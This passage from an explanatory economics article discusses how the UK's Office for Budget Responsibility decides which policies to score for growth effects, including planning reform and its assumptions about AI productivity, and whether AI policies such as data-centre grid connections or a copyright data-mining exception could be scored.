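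But the size of the difference probably depends on the market too. Even when a council releases a field, nobody will build on it if the homes would sell for less than they cost. The reform would therefore add fewer homes in a weak market, just as data access in the invented example was worth less without trained staff. Nobody can check this yet, because the housing ministry is still studying whether and how it can evaluate the reform.

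The OBR's record is another reason to think the estimate is too high. *The Missing Link*, a paper from the London economic research institute NIESR, criticises the OBR and most other forecasters for persistently overpredicting productivity since 2010. That criticism concerns forecasts for the whole economy, so it is only weak evidence about one planning rule.

The estimate could also be too low, because it covers mainly the first few years. The Institute for Government's *How can the OBR improve the way it judges the supply-side effects*, published before the reform, pointed out that easing planning restrictions takes time to lead to construction. The OBR expects a further gain of about 0.1% of GDP by 2034–35 as people move to more productive areas, but left it out of the 0.4%. The Cato Institute concluded instead that ministers should go much further, for example by automatically allowing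 denser rebuilding on London's postwar estates. The larger gain from that bigger reform would not show that the OBR had underestimated this one.

### Which policies the OBR will score

The OBR adjusts its forecast of potential output, the amount the economy can sustainably produce, only if credible evidence suggests that a policy's effect will be additional, durable and significant. "Significant" means at least 0.1% of potential output by the fifth year. The government must also have settled on the policy and given enough detail to assess it. The 0.1% threshold is stricter than earlier practice. The OBR's *Economic effects of policy changes* (2025) records that in March 2025 forecasters included an effect of 0.01% from the reversal of planned changes to incapacity benefit tests.

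Several large measures have failed to qualify.

| Measure | Likely effect | Why forecasters made no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Employment Rights Act 2025 | Negative | No clear evidence that it exceeds 0.1% |
| Trade agreement with India | Up to 0.13% of GDP by 2040, on the government's estimate | The gains build up too slowly |
| Welfare and job-support package, in March 2025 | Could raise or lower employment | The government supplied too little information |
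| Planning and Infrastructure Bill, in March 2025 | Possibly more business investment | The details were not ready |

In October 2026 forecasters made no adjustment for any new policy, although ministers had announced several that they hoped would raise long-term growth. An unscored policy may still have an effect. For example, the OBR thinks the Employment Rights Act will probably do some economic harm, but it will not give a figure because it cannot estimate how much.

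The OBR's *Monitoring and evaluating the supply side effects of policy measures* describes checks on 13 policies scored since 2023. Some have disappointed, including an expansion of talking therapies that the OBR had expected to put 10,000 more people in work but the government never delivered. The number of families using an expanded childcare offer is 17% above target, but the OBR did not raise its estimate of 60,000 extra people in work because some of the parents might have worked the same hours anyway. Estimates that infer output gains from a rise in AI use should likewise allow for output that might have been produced anyway.

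### AI in the official forecast

In its October 2026 central forecast, the OBR already assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, and it attributes none of that to a particular policy.

The planning figure is a level and the AI figure is a growth rate, so one year of AI's contribution is about as large as the entire planning gain in 2029–30. But the AI figure is only half the low end of the OECD range that other British officials use, and far below the 1.5 percentage points on which ministers base their £47 billion estimate.

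In November 2025 the OBR said AI could add as much as 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, mostly in the second half of that period, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). The OBR calls the scale and timing highly uncertain.

Current data are not enough to tell whether AI is already raising productivity growth. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 5.6% a year before the pandemic. But growth also rose from 1.1% to 3.2% in hotels and restaurants, where the OBR thinks AI has probably had less effect so far.

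Because the baseline already includes 0.2 points from AI, the forecaster would credit a new AI law only with gains beyond that. CCIA's estimate for preemption would not meet this standard.

### Could forecasters score an AI policy?

The OBR could estimate the planning reform's effect on GDP because the reform works through housebuilding, which can be counted. Statisticians record how many homes builders complete, and forecasters can compare the total with what they expected. The OBR could also learn from past variation in land values across uses and regions, and in house prices as supply changed. Critics on the left and right have accused it of bias, but it has no stake in the result, since it does not build homes or campaign for planning reform. The 0.2% estimate may still be wrong, but these conditions let a critic replace one judgement and recalculate the result.

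Grid connections for data centres share most of these features. The OBR thought the Planning and Infrastructure Bill's changes to electricity connections could affect business investment. Forecasters could count the megawatts connected each year and compare places where projects had waited for different lengths of time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reform connects 1,000 megawatts of data centres in 2030 instead of 2033, and that each megawatt adds £2 million a year to GDP. The gain is £2 billion a year, or about 0.07% of GDP, below the OBR's threshold. At 1,500 megawatts the gain would reach the 0.1% threshold, but it would not be durable because it would still end in 2033. To qualify, the reform would have to bring data centres that would never otherwise have come to Britain. Forecasters would also have to subtract the output of any factories or housing developments that lost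 their place in the connection queue.

That method could value the data centres but not the gains to companies that use AI. A British bank can run its AI on computers in Ireland or the United States, so estimating those gains would require evidence, beyond a count of megawatts, that local computing makes AI cheaper or better for British customers.

Copyright policy is much harder to score than planning reform. Officials have little to count because there is no known frontier training in Britain and most licence terms are secret. EU countries wrote their exception for commercial mining into national law at different times, so researchers can compare them. But companies across Europe could use many of the same American models during that period, so a comparison would probably miss most of the effect on adoption. Interested parties paid for the published British totals. The OBR also has no settled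 policy to score until the government chooses a rule.

The effect would not necessarily be too small for the OBR to score. One extra percentage point of AI adoption would add roughly £6 billion a year, as much as the planning reform. But the OBR had evidence on land and house prices for that reform, and there is no comparable evidence that a data-mining exception would raise adoption by one point. It would be better to start with the number of British companies that mine data commercially, because an exception would change what those companies may legally do. Officials could survey them before and after a change in the law, and compare them with similar companies in a country whose law stayed the same.
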